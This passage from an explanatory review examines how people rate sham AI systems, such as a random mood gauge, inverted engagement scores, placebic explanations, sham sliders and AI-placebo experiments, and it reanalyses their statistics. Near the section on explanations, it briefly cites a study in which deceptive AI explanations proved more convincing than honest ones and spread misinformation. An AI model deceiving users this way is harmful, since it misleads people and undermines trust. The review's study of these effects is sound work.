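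A sign test shows how surprising such a split is. It leaves out the neutral person and treats the other eleven as coin tosses, as if users in general were equally likely to lean either way. The chance that seven or more of them would say "accurate" is

(330 + 165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 ≈ 0.27

Including splits that lean just as far towards "inaccurate" doubles this probability, giving p ≈ 0.55. Seven against four is close to a tie, since the only more even split of eleven people is six against five. Ten of the eleven would have had to agree for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the share of users who would call the gauge accurate, among those with an opinion, is 31% to 89%.

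The median could have changed just as easily. With this split, a median of 5 means at least two people chose exactly 5. If two of them had chosen 4 instead, the median would have been 4, and the best-known finding about the E-meter would have been that people had no view of its accuracy.

Twelve ratings are too few to establish whether most users would find the gauge accurate, but that doesn't mean users saw through it. The result may matter even without a majority, since a mood app that misled even 31% of its users would mislead a lot of people. But this is a concern only if the people who said "accurate" meant it.

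### A rating without a zero point

A larger sample would solve only part of the problem. Even if a thousand people rated the random gauge and the median was still 5, we wouldn't know how much credit they were giving it, because we don't know what rating people give to a gauge they think is uninformative. Similarly, if a kitchen scale reads 50 grams when empty, we need to know that to work out how much the food weighs.

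People's default rating may differ from the midpoint of the questionnaire's scale. If they habitually give 5 to any web page that looks finished and responds when they type, the random gauge's rating of 5 reflects only that habit. If they habitually give 3 to free online gadgets, the gauge scored two points above their default. A single rating of one system is consistent with both possibilities. Springer and colleagues originally wanted to use the random gauge as a baseline for a working one. That is a good use for it, because any such habit would raise both gauges' ratings equally, provided they were tested under the same conditions.

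The closest thing to a baseline comes from *Progressive Disclosure*, in which Springer and Whittaker analysed ratings of the working E-meter by 74 people. Before using it, participants watched animations of two versions reacting to Latin filler text and predicted how accurate each would be for them. The researchers chose Latin so that people wouldn't judge the meter by its reactions to particular words. The average prediction was 4.24 for the plain gauge and 4.57 for a version that also highlighted individual words in colour.

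If these predictions used the same seven-point scale as the researchers' other accuracy questions, people leaned slightly towards "accurate" before the meter had assessed any of their writing. That lean could account for perhaps a quarter of a point of the random gauge's rating. This estimate is rough because it compares an average with a median and one group of people with another. The predictions may also reflect a real expectation that such software works, not just a habit of giving kind answers.

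### Three medians for two meters

The working E-meter's median of 6, from the 41 users described earlier, looks like evidence that people could tell it from the random one. But the 74 people in *Progressive Disclosure* used the same mood model, and their median was "slightly accurate", the same as for the random gauge. The studies also differed in many other ways:

| | Random meter, 12 people | Working meter, 41 people | Working meter, 74 people |
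|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | Slightly accurate | Accurate | Slightly accurate |
| Year of paper | 2017 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Recruitment | Researchers' connections and Reddit | Amazon's paid-task site | Amazon's paid-task site |
| Pay | None for the Reddit volunteers | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Mental health screening | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Writing task | A paragraph on each of three events | At least 100 words on one experience | At least 100 words on one experience, done twice |
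| Versions each person used | One | One | Both |
| People excluded afterwards | None reported | None reported | 26 of 100 |

Ratings in the two working-meter studies differ by one point, even though both used the same algorithm. The one-point gap between the random meter and the 41-person study could therefore have come from differences in the people, the task or the procedure. For the same reason, the matching medians in the first and last columns don't show that a random meter does as well as a working one.

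It is hard to guess whether each difference raised or lowered the ratings. Paid workers may rate more generously than volunteers, or just more quickly. Writing about one experience instead of three gives the gauge a clearer mood to identify, which makes its correct readings more convincing and its errors more obvious. The screening probably removed some people who were feeling low, whose writing might have been easier or harder to assess.

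Two details of the larger study also support the sceptic. The researchers dropped 26 of the 100 recruits because of their answers to the open-ended questions. If those answers were careless, the same people's ratings probably were too, so a study that keeps everyone will include some ratings that mean very little. The remaining ratings were bimodal, meaning they clustered around two values. A median can then fall between a satisfied group and a dissatisfied one, and reflect hardly anyone's opinion.

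### Preferring the interviewer's phone

People may also rate technology highly to please whoever made it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. They interviewed 200 male students at an elite scientific institute and 250 male auto rickshaw drivers, all in Bangalore. Each man watched a 21-second music video on two identical phones and said which looked better, or whether they looked the same. In most conditions, the interviewer pointed to one phone and said, "this phone uses my new player".

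In the first experiment, the two videos were identical as well. In the second, the interviewer's phone had a visibly worse copy, with the resolution cut from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and half as many frames per second. One interviewer was a local woman, and the other was a white foreigner who needed a translator to talk to the drivers. There were 50 men in each condition:

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred interviewer's video | Preferred other video | Saw no difference |
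|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical videos** | | | |
| Students, local | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Students, foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Drivers, local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Drivers, foreign | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| **Interviewer's video worse** | | | |
| Students, foreign | 10 | 38 | 2 |
| Drivers, local | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign | 27 | 19 | 4 |

Across the first experiment, 103 men preferred the interviewer's video and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. When the interviewers didn't link themselves to either phone, only 1 of 50 students and 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse copy. A single remark by the foreign interviewer raised these numbers to 10 students and 27 drivers.

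The E-meter's users resembled the students more than the drivers, since most came from a community that tends to be comfortable with technology. Among students who met the local interviewer, the ratio was 1.7 to 1, about the same as the E-meter's seven to four. So modest goodwill towards the researchers could produce a split like the E-meter's even if the gauge had impressed nobody. But the match may be a coincidence. Choosing between two phones differs from rating one gauge, and the students' ratio was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.10).

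The E-meter's users also had less reason to please anyone than the Bangalore participants, who gave their answers in person to a woman who had just told them the player was hers. The Reddit volunteers filled in a web form for strangers, and the sentence under the gauge didn't identify the algorithm's maker. Flattery seems more likely among the four participants whom the researchers recruited through their own connections. The paper doesn't rule out that all four rated the gauge favourably, in which case the volunteers split about three to four against it.

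### Politeness to the computer itself

Users could still give flattering ratings on a web form if people are polite to machines, as Clifford Nass and colleagues argued in the 1990s. Their experiments relied on people's habit of judging a teacher's performance more kindly when the teacher asks than when someone else does.

Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, where CASA stands for "computers are social actors". A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and then praised its own teaching while going over the answers. Participants then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm", either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. In the original experiment, with ten people in each group, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and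 4.5 on the other one.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with an average of 5.7 in both groups. She suggests that people in the early 1990s reacted socially to computers because such interactions were new to them, and that the effect fades as a technology becomes familiar. Another possibility she mentions is that people now assume computers are connected, and so were polite on both machines in case their answers on the second reached the first.

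Other attempts have also failed to support the politeness result. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* reports that 25 people who tried handheld computers or a smartphone listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, a replication database entry, lists one follow-up to the 1999 paper by Nass, Moon and Carney, a 2020 study with robots whose data did not support the hypotheses. Heyselaar cites several studies that did find social responses to then-new technology, including a voice-operated navigation system. A gauge that claimed to read feelings as people typed was fairly new in 2017, so users may have been polite to the E-meter, but the evidence for this is weak. The original politeness result also shows the risk of small samples, since a large difference among twenty people disappeared among 132.

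The tutoring experiment supports the sceptic in a different way, because the tutor was partly a sham. Participants heard that it would choose facts to suit what they already knew, but everyone got the same 20 facts in the same order. It also told everyone they had answered the same eight questions correctly, although those questions had no correct answers. Heyselaar's participants still rated it 5.7 on nine-point scales, slightly above the midpoint. They weren't judging accuracy alone, and they may have enjoyed the facts. Still, mild approval may be the usual reaction to a harmless program in a study, whether or not it does what it claims.

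### What the sceptic has to explain

Users' written comments are the best evidence that some of them did believe in the random E-meter. A user could rate the gauge highly out of politeness without having any theory of how it worked, but Participant 9 thought it responded positively to words about family.

Users of the working meter also came up with theories that nobody had suggested to them. After trying both versions in *Progressive Disclosure*, 37 of the 74 people preferred the plain gauge to the one with highlighted words. Nearly a quarter of these 37 said that the plain gauge took their writing as a whole into account. But both versions used the same model, which only added up the weights of individual words. Courtesy doesn't explain why someone would credit only one version with this ability.

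Written reasons are limited evidence, though. Springer and Whittaker asked for at least two reasons for each choice, which may have led some people to invent one. The Bangalore participants gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical videos, with one student praising the interviewer's player for its "better frame rate" and clear resolution. Dell and colleagues think such participants sincerely believed what they said, and conclude that researchers can't take even detailed and convincing opinions at face value.

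This conclusion is a problem for the sceptical view that favourable ratings are empty. If an interviewer's hint can make people see a difference between identical videos, a sentence under a gauge could make them see random movements as accurate. Their ratings would then be a fair guide to what they believed, though not to how well the gauge worked.

The written evidence on the random E-meter comes from the seven participants quoted in the 2017 paper, some of whom were explaining why the gauge was wrong. Their comments are good evidence that a few people thought a random gauge was responding to their words. They don't show how accurate the other participants thought it was, or how many would have bet money on its next reading.

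Larger studies of invented output answer the objection about sample size. The 238 people in the investment study found made-up predictions fairly convincing, but only when the predictions were favourable, and a forecast is harder to check than a mood reading. Springer and Whittaker also cite an experiment in which people felt more satisfied with a news feed when it had placebo controls, although being satisfied with a feed is different from rating it as accurate.

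The investment study also makes it unlikely that people give everything the same generous rating, and so does the correlation between expectation violation and ratings of the plain working E-meter. But neither result could reveal whether everyone adds an extra point out of courtesy, because the differences between their ratings would stay the same, and so would the correlation. Without that point, the random gauge's median rating would be 4, halfway between "very inaccurate" and "very accurate".

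## When users notice that a reading is wrong

If users accept readings out of deference to the system, they should accept even a clear error, such as a gauge that drops to the bottom of its scale while they write about a wonderful day. If they rely on their own judgment and the readings match it by chance, they should reject that error. Either kind of user might overlook a small error, so a few researchers have produced clear ones on purpose to separate the two explanations.

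### Engagement scores turned upside down

In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Yadnakudige Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), participants worked through questions while a model scored their engagement from video on a scale from 0 to 100. They were shown the score and could agree or disagree with it and correct it. The model was 80% accurate on its test recordings.

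In the first scenario, 33 people saw the model's real scores. In the second, 29 of them saw scores that the researchers had inverted with the formula |100 − x|, where x is the real score. In the third, the same 29 saw real scores again, but the researchers told them that the model had performed poorly in the past.

The inversion does much more damage to some scores than to others:

90 becomes |100 − 90| = 10

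55 becomes |100 − 55| = 45

The first score is now 80 points off, and someone absorbed in the task should see that it is wrong. The second has moved by only ten points, which few people would notice. A score of 50 doesn't change at all. If the real scores were spread evenly over the scale, inverting them would shift them by 50 points on average, while replacing them with random numbers would shift them by only 33. Inverted scores are therefore easier to catch than random ones. Anyone who spotted the inversion could also recover the real score by subtracting the displayed score from 100.

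Most people agreed with the real scores and most disagreed with the inverted ones. When the real scores came with a warning, opinion was more evenly divided. The link between scenario and agreement was strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.000007). Together these two figures imply a chi-square of about 23.6 and a total of

N = 23.6 / 0.51² ≈ 91 answers.

The analysis apparently used one verdict per person in each scenario, for a total of 91 (33 + 29 + 29). Many splits would produce a link of about this strength. For example, 29 of 33 people might have agreed with the real scores, 8 of 29 with the inverted ones, and 16 of 29 with the real scores after the warning. If the true figures were close to these, a sizeable minority accepted an inverted score.

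Compared with the first scenario, people's corrections differed by 0.73 standard deviations when the scores were inverted and by 0.55 when the scores were real but came with a warning that the model was bad. Those two scenarios differed from each other by only 0.16. The warning therefore changed people's corrections almost as much as inverting the scores did. Thirteen of the 29 participants relabelled scores after the warning, more than in any other scenario. Fewer than 13 relabelled the inverted scores, even though most people disagreed with them, so some evidently noticed an error and did not correct it.

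These results count against the strongest form of deference, in which people accept whatever the software displays. But the researchers had asked participants to look for mistakes and correct them, which would lead them to find more. The warning may also have worked so well because participants had probably just seen the inverted scores, which gave them good reason to believe it. The first scenario also used open-ended questions while the other two used puzzles, which may have changed how engaged people were.

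*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) similarly reports that people didn't trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time, whatever explanation came with it. But this classifier, like the inverted scores, was consistently wrong. A random tool that labels days as good or bad will be right about half the time, and its mistakes follow no pattern that a user could learn.

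### False signals that seem more accurate than true ones

People can reject a wrong reading only if they have some idea of the right one. Ehlers, Grimmer and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of sham feedback on physiological processing during fear-driven stimulation*, tested this with pupil size, which few people can sense but which increases with emotional arousal. Volunteers listened to screams, pleasant sounds and neutral sounds while a red circle on a screen displayed the size of their pupils. On some trials the circle was truthful. On others, the researchers made it grow too much or shrink. After each trial, participants rated how well the circle matched what they felt in their bodies, from 0 (no match) to 100 (perfect match):

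| Sound | True signal | Exaggerated signal | Weakened signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64 | 64 | 66 |
| Screams | 66 | 76 | 61 |
| Pleasant | 67 | 64 | 67 |

For neutral and pleasant sounds, the false signals scored about as well as the true one. For screams, the exaggerated signal scored significantly better than the true one, presumably because people expect to react strongly to a scream. The weakened signal scored lowest, but the researchers detected no clear difference between it and the true one.

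The most convincing signal was a false one, which is evidence against the view that people check a reading against their own state. They seem to have checked it against what anyone would expect to feel in that situation. A mood gauge that fell whenever someone described a funeral would be convincing for the same reason, even if the writer had felt mostly relief. The random E-meter matched expectations only in part, because its needle moved at the right moments, just after a long word, but in a random direction.

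In pilot tests, participants kept reporting that the weakened signal didn't match their bodies, so Ehlers and colleagues reduced the distortion until the complaints stopped. They suspect that a pupil shrinking just as a scream begins looks unnatural and makes people sceptical. The E-meter's designers had likewise used their first four participants to find and remove whatever seemed wrong.

In a second experiment, the false signals were recorded skin conductance curves. The strong version followed the natural response to a fright, climbing steeply one or two seconds after the sound began, peaking after four or five seconds and then slowly falling. Participants saw their true signal for seven sounds and then, without knowing it, false curves for eight more.

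Only 1 of 25 people in the first experiment said the signal seemed unrelated to her body, and 4 of 28 in the second noticed that it didn't always match. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers only asked for general comments at the end and some people may not have mentioned their doubts. Ehlers and colleagues think the second experiment's smooth curves suited a single scream better than the rapid noises of a fight, which may have revealed the deception. They excluded all five doubters from their analysis, so their findings about how false signals affect the body apply only to people who voiced no doubt.

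### Twenty sessions of sham biofeedback

A single session gives people little time to become suspicious. Ratajczak, Hajnowski and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Methodological Tools for Behavioral Interventions*, kept up a deception for 20 sessions of 20 minutes each. Their 57 healthy young volunteers in Toruń, Poland, were learning to make their heart rate rise and fall in a smooth rhythm, mainly by breathing slowly. Twenty-eight saw their own heart rate on a screen, while the other 29 saw animations that supposedly responded to their hearts but were recordings of the researchers' own sessions.

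The researchers arranged the recordings to match the progress a beginner would expect to make. Each person began with poor sessions at the easiest level and later saw better ones. The difficulty rose only after a recording of a good session, and some people never reached the highest level used, just as some real trainees didn't.

After all 20 sessions, 13 of the 29 users given sham training (45%) reported that it had affected their mental functioning, compared with 20 of the 27 users given real training who answered (74%). The difference is statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 54 percentage points. Ratajczak and colleagues had expected the two groups to experience the training alike.

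The question was about the training's effects, not the display's accuracy, so the answers don't show that over half the sham users detected the deception. Someone could trust the display completely and still feel no different. The real training may also have worked better than the sham.

The 45% probably also includes some people who did benefit. Everyone had the same breathing instructions, and six sham users produced the heart rhythm that the real training aimed for, without genuine feedback. When the researchers left those six out, the share reporting a mental effect fell to 9 of 23, or 39%. Four of the six must therefore have reported an effect, and they may well have been right. People can credit a sham display for the effect of something useful they do while watching it, just as they might credit a diary app when the writing itself made them feel better.

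Other differences between the groups were smaller or faded. After ten sessions, nine real users and three sham users reported a physical effect, while seven sham users and only one real user said that the training made them tired. Neither difference was still significant after 20 sessions. If sham users had gradually realized that the animations had nothing to do with them, we might expect the groups' answers to most questions to differ more over time.

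### Watches that contradict their wearers

Outside the laboratory, people often know that a reading is wrong and keep using the device. *The Data-Expectation Gap*, which draws on product reviews and a field study of smartwatches, describes a watch that counted climbed floors in a house without stairs. It also describes a person who earned a badge for 30,000 steps without wearing the watch, which had counted vibrations from construction work as steps. The person knew the count was absurd but felt motivated to walk another 5,000 steps for the next badge.

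Another person, who had bought a heart-rate monitor to manage anxiety, stopped using it after hearing that it was inaccurate. This doubt came from other people, as it did for the participants whom Yadnakudige Subramanya and colleagues warned about their model. Hearing that a system is inaccurate can evidently make users doubt it, which its errors sometimes fail to do.

The same paper describes two ways wearers check their devices. Some notice in passing whether the data fit their experience, which is roughly what E-meter users did. Others run proper comparisons, for example with a second device. Both methods often lead to wrong conclusions, partly because people don't know what the device measures. Wearers also tend to tolerate consistent errors, but not errors that concern their health.

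People who trust their bodily sensations more, such as some experienced exercisers, mainly use the data to confirm what they already think, so they are probably the least likely to defer to it.

### Colouring the words

If users struggle to judge a reading by itself, showing them which words produced it might help. Springer and Whittaker tried this with the working E-meter. For 18 of their 41 participants, the page coloured each word the model used, with green for words it associated with a positive mood and orange or red for negative ones. The colours stayed on the screen, so people could recheck them.

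This loosened the connection between expectation violation and accuracy ratings. Among people who saw only the gauge, the two were very closely related. Among those who also saw coloured words, the correlation was only −0.175, too weak to distinguish from zero with 18 people. Springer and Whittaker describe the pattern with a regression:

rating = 6.99 − 1.74v − 1.41h + 1.06hv

Here v is the expectation violation in points, and h is 1 for people who saw highlighted words and 0 for everyone else. The last term lets the effect of a mismatch depend on whether there was highlighting. The equation predicts these ratings on the seven-point scale:

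| Expectation violation | Gauge only | Gauge and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Highlighting lowered the ratings of people who agreed with the gauge and raised those of people who didn't. The two predictions cross at 1.41 / 1.06, or about 1.3 points.

The printed statistics contain a mistake, because two of the p-values don't match the coefficients and standard errors beside them. For expectation violation, −1.736 / 0.601 is about −2.9, which implies p ≈ 0.006, but the paper gives p < 0.0001. For highlighting, −1.406 / 0.198 is about −7.1, which implies p < 0.0001, but the paper gives 0.007. Someone may have swapped the two standard errors, but reversing the swap would fix only the first p-value and make the second about 0.025. The figures for the last term, which matters most here, are consistent (p = 0.022), though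 with 41 people the evidence is still moderate.

The participants' comments explain both parts of the pattern. One person wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw the program treat "thrilled" as very positive. Another complained that the rating dropped sharply at the word "mad", which was only a small part of the story. People who saw only the needle could have missed such errors and been satisfied with the reading.

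The colours showed people who disagreed with the gauge that it was working in a sensible way, even though they didn't make its readings any more accurate. One student in the earlier study had called the plain gauge inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the colours, the student worked out that the program scored words one at a time, and so had rated a story about a best friend's arrest too positively because of the words "best friend".

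Without the colours, people often guessed wildly wrong about how the gauge worked. Two participants thought it reacted to how fast they typed, and one of them also suspected the length of the text. The random E-meter moved only for words above a certain length, so a theory about length would have been closer to the truth than any theory about feelings.

Nobody has reported adding highlighting to the random E-meter. Colours that accurately showed its random movements would probably have exposed it. In an entry with ten clearly positive or negative words, random colours would get at least two of them wrong 99% of the time, and users would find it hard to excuse an error such as "funeral" in bright green. The colours would also stay visible, whereas a user watching the needle has to remember which way it moved for each word.

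But a designer could also fake the colours by taking them from an ordinary list of positive and negative terms and leaving the needle random. The colours would look reasonable, and users might assume that the needle showed their total. If they reacted as Springer and Whittaker's participants did, the highlighting would improve the gauge's ratings among the people whose readings were most wrong.

### Explanations that explain nothing

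An explanation can sway people even when it gives no real reason. In a 1970s experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information to the request. Psychologists call such an explanation placebic.

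Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten read that the algorithm used the mother's details to calculate her calorie needs and body mass index.

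All ten people who saw detailed explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine who saw empty explanations but only two of the ten who saw none. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with detailed ones. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the detailed explanations described calculations that never took place.

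The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. With ten people per group, a difference of four to none could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). The empty explanation for the meals also had some content, because it contained a promise of "the best result" from the recommended dish. The four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise.

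*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a larger study, distinguishes satisfaction from understanding. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim American Social Security benefits, a task few of them knew much about. Everyone saw the right answers during practice. A third also got useful explanations, and another third got explanations that contained no new information. All three groups then took a test without help.

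People found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but those who got useful explanations made smaller errors on the test than those who got empty ones. They also earned larger bonuses than people who got empty explanations or none. Empty explanations were not detectably better than none. Shymanski and colleagues mention related research in which people felt they understood a system after seeing a few explanations, then rated their understanding lower after a test on it. A user who has to predict the next mood reading may similarly discover that she can't.

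Some bad explanations make people more critical. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In the 2019 study with the 3% classifier, nonsensical explanations also reduced trust in a classifier that was right 76% of the time. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and people generally leaned towards their own intuition.

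The difference may be whether the explanation contains anything to dispute. People can see when a program has highlighted the wrong part of a picture. An explanation such as "Because the algorithm takes them into account" makes no claim that a user could find to be wrong. The sentence under the E-meter's gauge was similar, since it stated only the algorithm's purpose. But explanations with more substance can mislead people too. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found what its title states, and also that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation.

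### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, suggests that letting users adjust a system doesn't necessarily help them test it, because they may not notice when a control has no effect. People browsed a social media feed with a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts would be. They were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the posts weren't what they expected, they often blamed themselves, much as one E-meter user attributed the gauge's error to having written too little.

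The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but a larger study found much smaller differences. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) gave 762 American adults a Twitter feed to browse for a minute, with either no slider, a working slider or a slider that only shuffled the posts. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups, equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, was between a working slider and a shuffled feed with no slider.

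Only 64 of the 226 people with the sham slider used it. Those who did were probably slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control. Their estimated chance of feeling in control was 12%, compared with 8% for people who left it alone. Pressing a button that only swapped the first two conversations had little effect, so the pleasure of clicking doesn't seem to explain the difference. Hsu and colleagues think people who expected the slider to improve the feed were more likely to use it and then to see an improvement.

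They also suggest a less psychological reason for the stronger effect in 2018. The original feed displayed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones even when its setting had no effect on which posts appeared. In the later study, people could get more posts by scrolling. Some of the original participants may have been more satisfied because the sham slider gave them more to read.

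## Whether the AI label itself raises ratings

The random E-meter study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether calling the gauge an intelligent algorithm raised its ratings. Other researchers have compared people's reactions to the same system with and without a claim that AI is involved. If the claim changes what people expect, experience or achieve when no AI is helping them, researchers call this an AI placebo effect.

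People's expectations of an AI tool, their opinions after using it and their actual performance don't always match. Someone might expect an AI writing aid to help her but decide after using it that it didn't, or she might be convinced that it helped when she wrote no faster. E-meter users rated accuracy after use, so an experiment that measures only expectations provides little evidence about why those ratings were favourable.

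### A game that supposedly adapted to its players

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, had 21 students play two 20-minute sessions of Don't Starve, a survival game with a randomly generated map. They told the students that one session had "adaptive AI", which would adjust the world to the player's skill, and that the other had standard AI. Both sessions used the ordinary random game. Players still felt more immersed in the supposedly adaptive session, averaging 119.9 on an immersion questionnaire, compared with 111.9 in the other (p = 0.011).

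Players found plenty to interpret in the random maps. One thought the AI was supplying resources as needed, while another thought it was moving useful things further away. Eleven players found the adaptive session harder and ten found it easier, about what we would expect by chance. Players could fit opposite events to the same belief, as could the E-meter users who experimented with the gauge.

These players may have noticed differences only because they were comparing two sessions. In a second experiment, 40 people played once, and only half of them heard about the adaptive AI. That half again felt more immersed (124.2 against 116.0, p = 0.019). They also agreed more strongly that the game had matched the challenge to their skills (an average of 3.5 out of 5 against 2.5). This resembles an accuracy rating, because players were judging whether the system did what the researchers had said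 it would. Their average was only half a point above the midpoint, which is about as mild as "slightly accurate".

Neither experiment isolated the effect of the word "AI". In the first, players were told that both sessions had AI, and only the claim that it adapted differed. In the second, the comparison group heard no claim, so any promise that the game would respond to its players might have had the same effect. Players had some reason to expect adaptation to improve the game. Denisova and Cairns (2019) note in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* that real adaptation does improve players' experience.

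The 2015 paper doesn't report what players expected beforehand. Players who heard about the AI and those who didn't rated their own performance about the same. The researchers write that the group who heard about the AI also tended to enjoy the game more, but the averages show the reverse (4.25 against 4.60), so either that statement or the averages must be wrong.

### Word puzzles and a webcam

Kosch and colleagues measured all three outcomes in their word-puzzle experiments. In the first experiment, they analysed 255 of the 369 participants, excluding those who had misunderstood the instructions or barely tried. Some participants read that the puzzles would get harder after correct answers and easier after a run of mistakes. Others read about the webcam AI mentioned earlier, which supposedly used a neural network to judge their stress and mental effort from their heart rate and face. The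 rest expected no help.

The researchers count both kinds of help as AI, although a very simple program could follow the rule about mistakes. Yet the rule worked better as a placebo. People who read about it expected to do better than people who expected no help (p = 0.001), and they still rated their performance higher afterwards (p = 0.022). The neural network didn't clearly raise expectations (p = 0.086), and it made no detectable difference to how people rated their performance afterwards. This suggests that an impressive description isn't enough to produce the placebo effect.

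Both descriptions raised people's ratings of how well the system worked. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the puzzles had adapted to the task difficulty. Those who expected no adaptation gave an average of 3.5, while those who read about the neural network gave 4.0 and those who read about the simple rule gave 4.3. The E-meter study had no baseline like the group that expected no adaptation. If the E-meter's description had a similar effect, it would account for roughly half to three-quarters of a point of the median rating of 5.

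Another set of questions comes closer to mood reading, because it asked whether the puzzles had adapted to the participant's stress. Scores could range from 5 to 35. Dividing them by the five questions gives these averages on a seven-point scale:

| What participants read | Adapted to my stress |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.0 |
| Puzzles respond to mistakes | 3.3 |
| AI reads stress through the webcam | 3.8 |

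People who had read about the webcam gave significantly higher scores than either of the other groups, so the false claim made them more inclined to believe that the system was responding to their stress. But their average was still slightly below the midpoint of 4, so as a group they leaned slightly towards disbelief.

In the second experiment, the researchers analysed data from 75 of 100 recruits, who each solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. This time the AI clearly raised people's expectations. It also raised their ratings of their own performance afterwards, although ratings fell by more than a point on average once people had tried the puzzles. The effect may have been stronger here because everyone compared the AI directly with having no help.

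The supposed AI didn't improve performance. People solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without it, or a little over 24 out of 40 each time. Beforehand, they had predicted about 24 correct answers with the AI and 21 without it, so their average prediction was almost exactly right with the AI but about three too low without it.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more benefit from the AI tended to do relatively better with it (r = 0.28), so belief may have helped some people. But half the participants predicted their results with AI after finishing the puzzles without it, and that experience could have influenced both their predictions and their later performance.

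### A warning that the AI would make things worse

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Agnes Kloft and colleagues tested whether people expect to do worse when they are falsely told that an AI lowers performance. They recruited 66 people and analysed data from 64. Participants saw a letter flash on a screen for a twentieth of a second, then chose which of two letters it had been. An AI supposedly adjusted the pace of the task to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers. Half the participants read that the system was reliable and had improved other people's performance. The other half read that it was unreliable and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed.

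Both groups thought they would do better with the AI active, and the researchers detected no clear difference between the groups. People's estimates from before and after the task averaged about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. They actually got about 180 right either way.

The researchers conclude that the placebo effect is "robust to negative descriptions", but their experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect from the negative description. People who read it rated the AI's benefit 0.46 points lower on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 1.00 points lower to 0.06 points higher.

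An online follow-up suggests that some people hadn't taken in the warning. The researchers gave everyone the negative description and analysed answers from 90 people, about half of whom could continue only after correctly answering questions about it. The others expected the AI to help them get about 20 more answers right. Those who had to understand the warning expected fewer than three more, which was not distinguishable from none, but they were still mildly optimistic on the vaguer questions about speed and overall performance. One participant in the study assumed that AI models improve performance in general and had "no doubt that this one will do the same".

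Kloft and colleagues also report a small improvement in actual performance. With the AI supposedly active, people responded in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and their accuracy was 90.1% instead of 89.4%. The difference in speed is only 0.12 standard deviations. A simple paired comparison across the 58 people in this analysis would give

t = 0.12 × √58 ≈ 0.9,

which is far from statistically significant. The researchers' model found a clear difference because it analysed more than 22,000 separate responses. It apparently allowed people to differ in their overall speed, but not in how much the AI affected them, which can make a small average difference look more certain than it is.

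Belief in the AI is also an uncertain explanation for the improvement in speed. After learning about the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they hadn't believed in the AI and 27 said they had been somewhat suspicious. The improvement didn't depend on these answers. If belief had caused it, the improvement should have been smaller among people who didn't believe in the AI, though participants may have misremembered what they believed.

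### An ordinary mouse described as AI-assisted

Companies have a commercial reason to raise expectations this way. AI washing is marketing that exaggerates how much AI a product contains or what the AI can do. For example, some computer mice sold as AI-assisted are ordinary mice with a button that opens a chatbot.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Nick von Felten and colleagues gave 28 students the same ordinary office mouse under three descriptions: a normal mouse, a mouse with AI that predicted and smoothed their movements, and a mouse with AI that responded to signals from their body. For the third description, students rested their free hand on a fake sensor. The researchers also staged a small setup error to make the AI more convincing.

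Students rated how well they expected to do with each mouse compared with the others, from 1 ("worse") to 7 ("better"). The normal mouse averaged 3.6, and the two AI versions averaged 5.6. Adding a body sensor and a more elaborate story to the simpler AI claim raised expectations almost no further.

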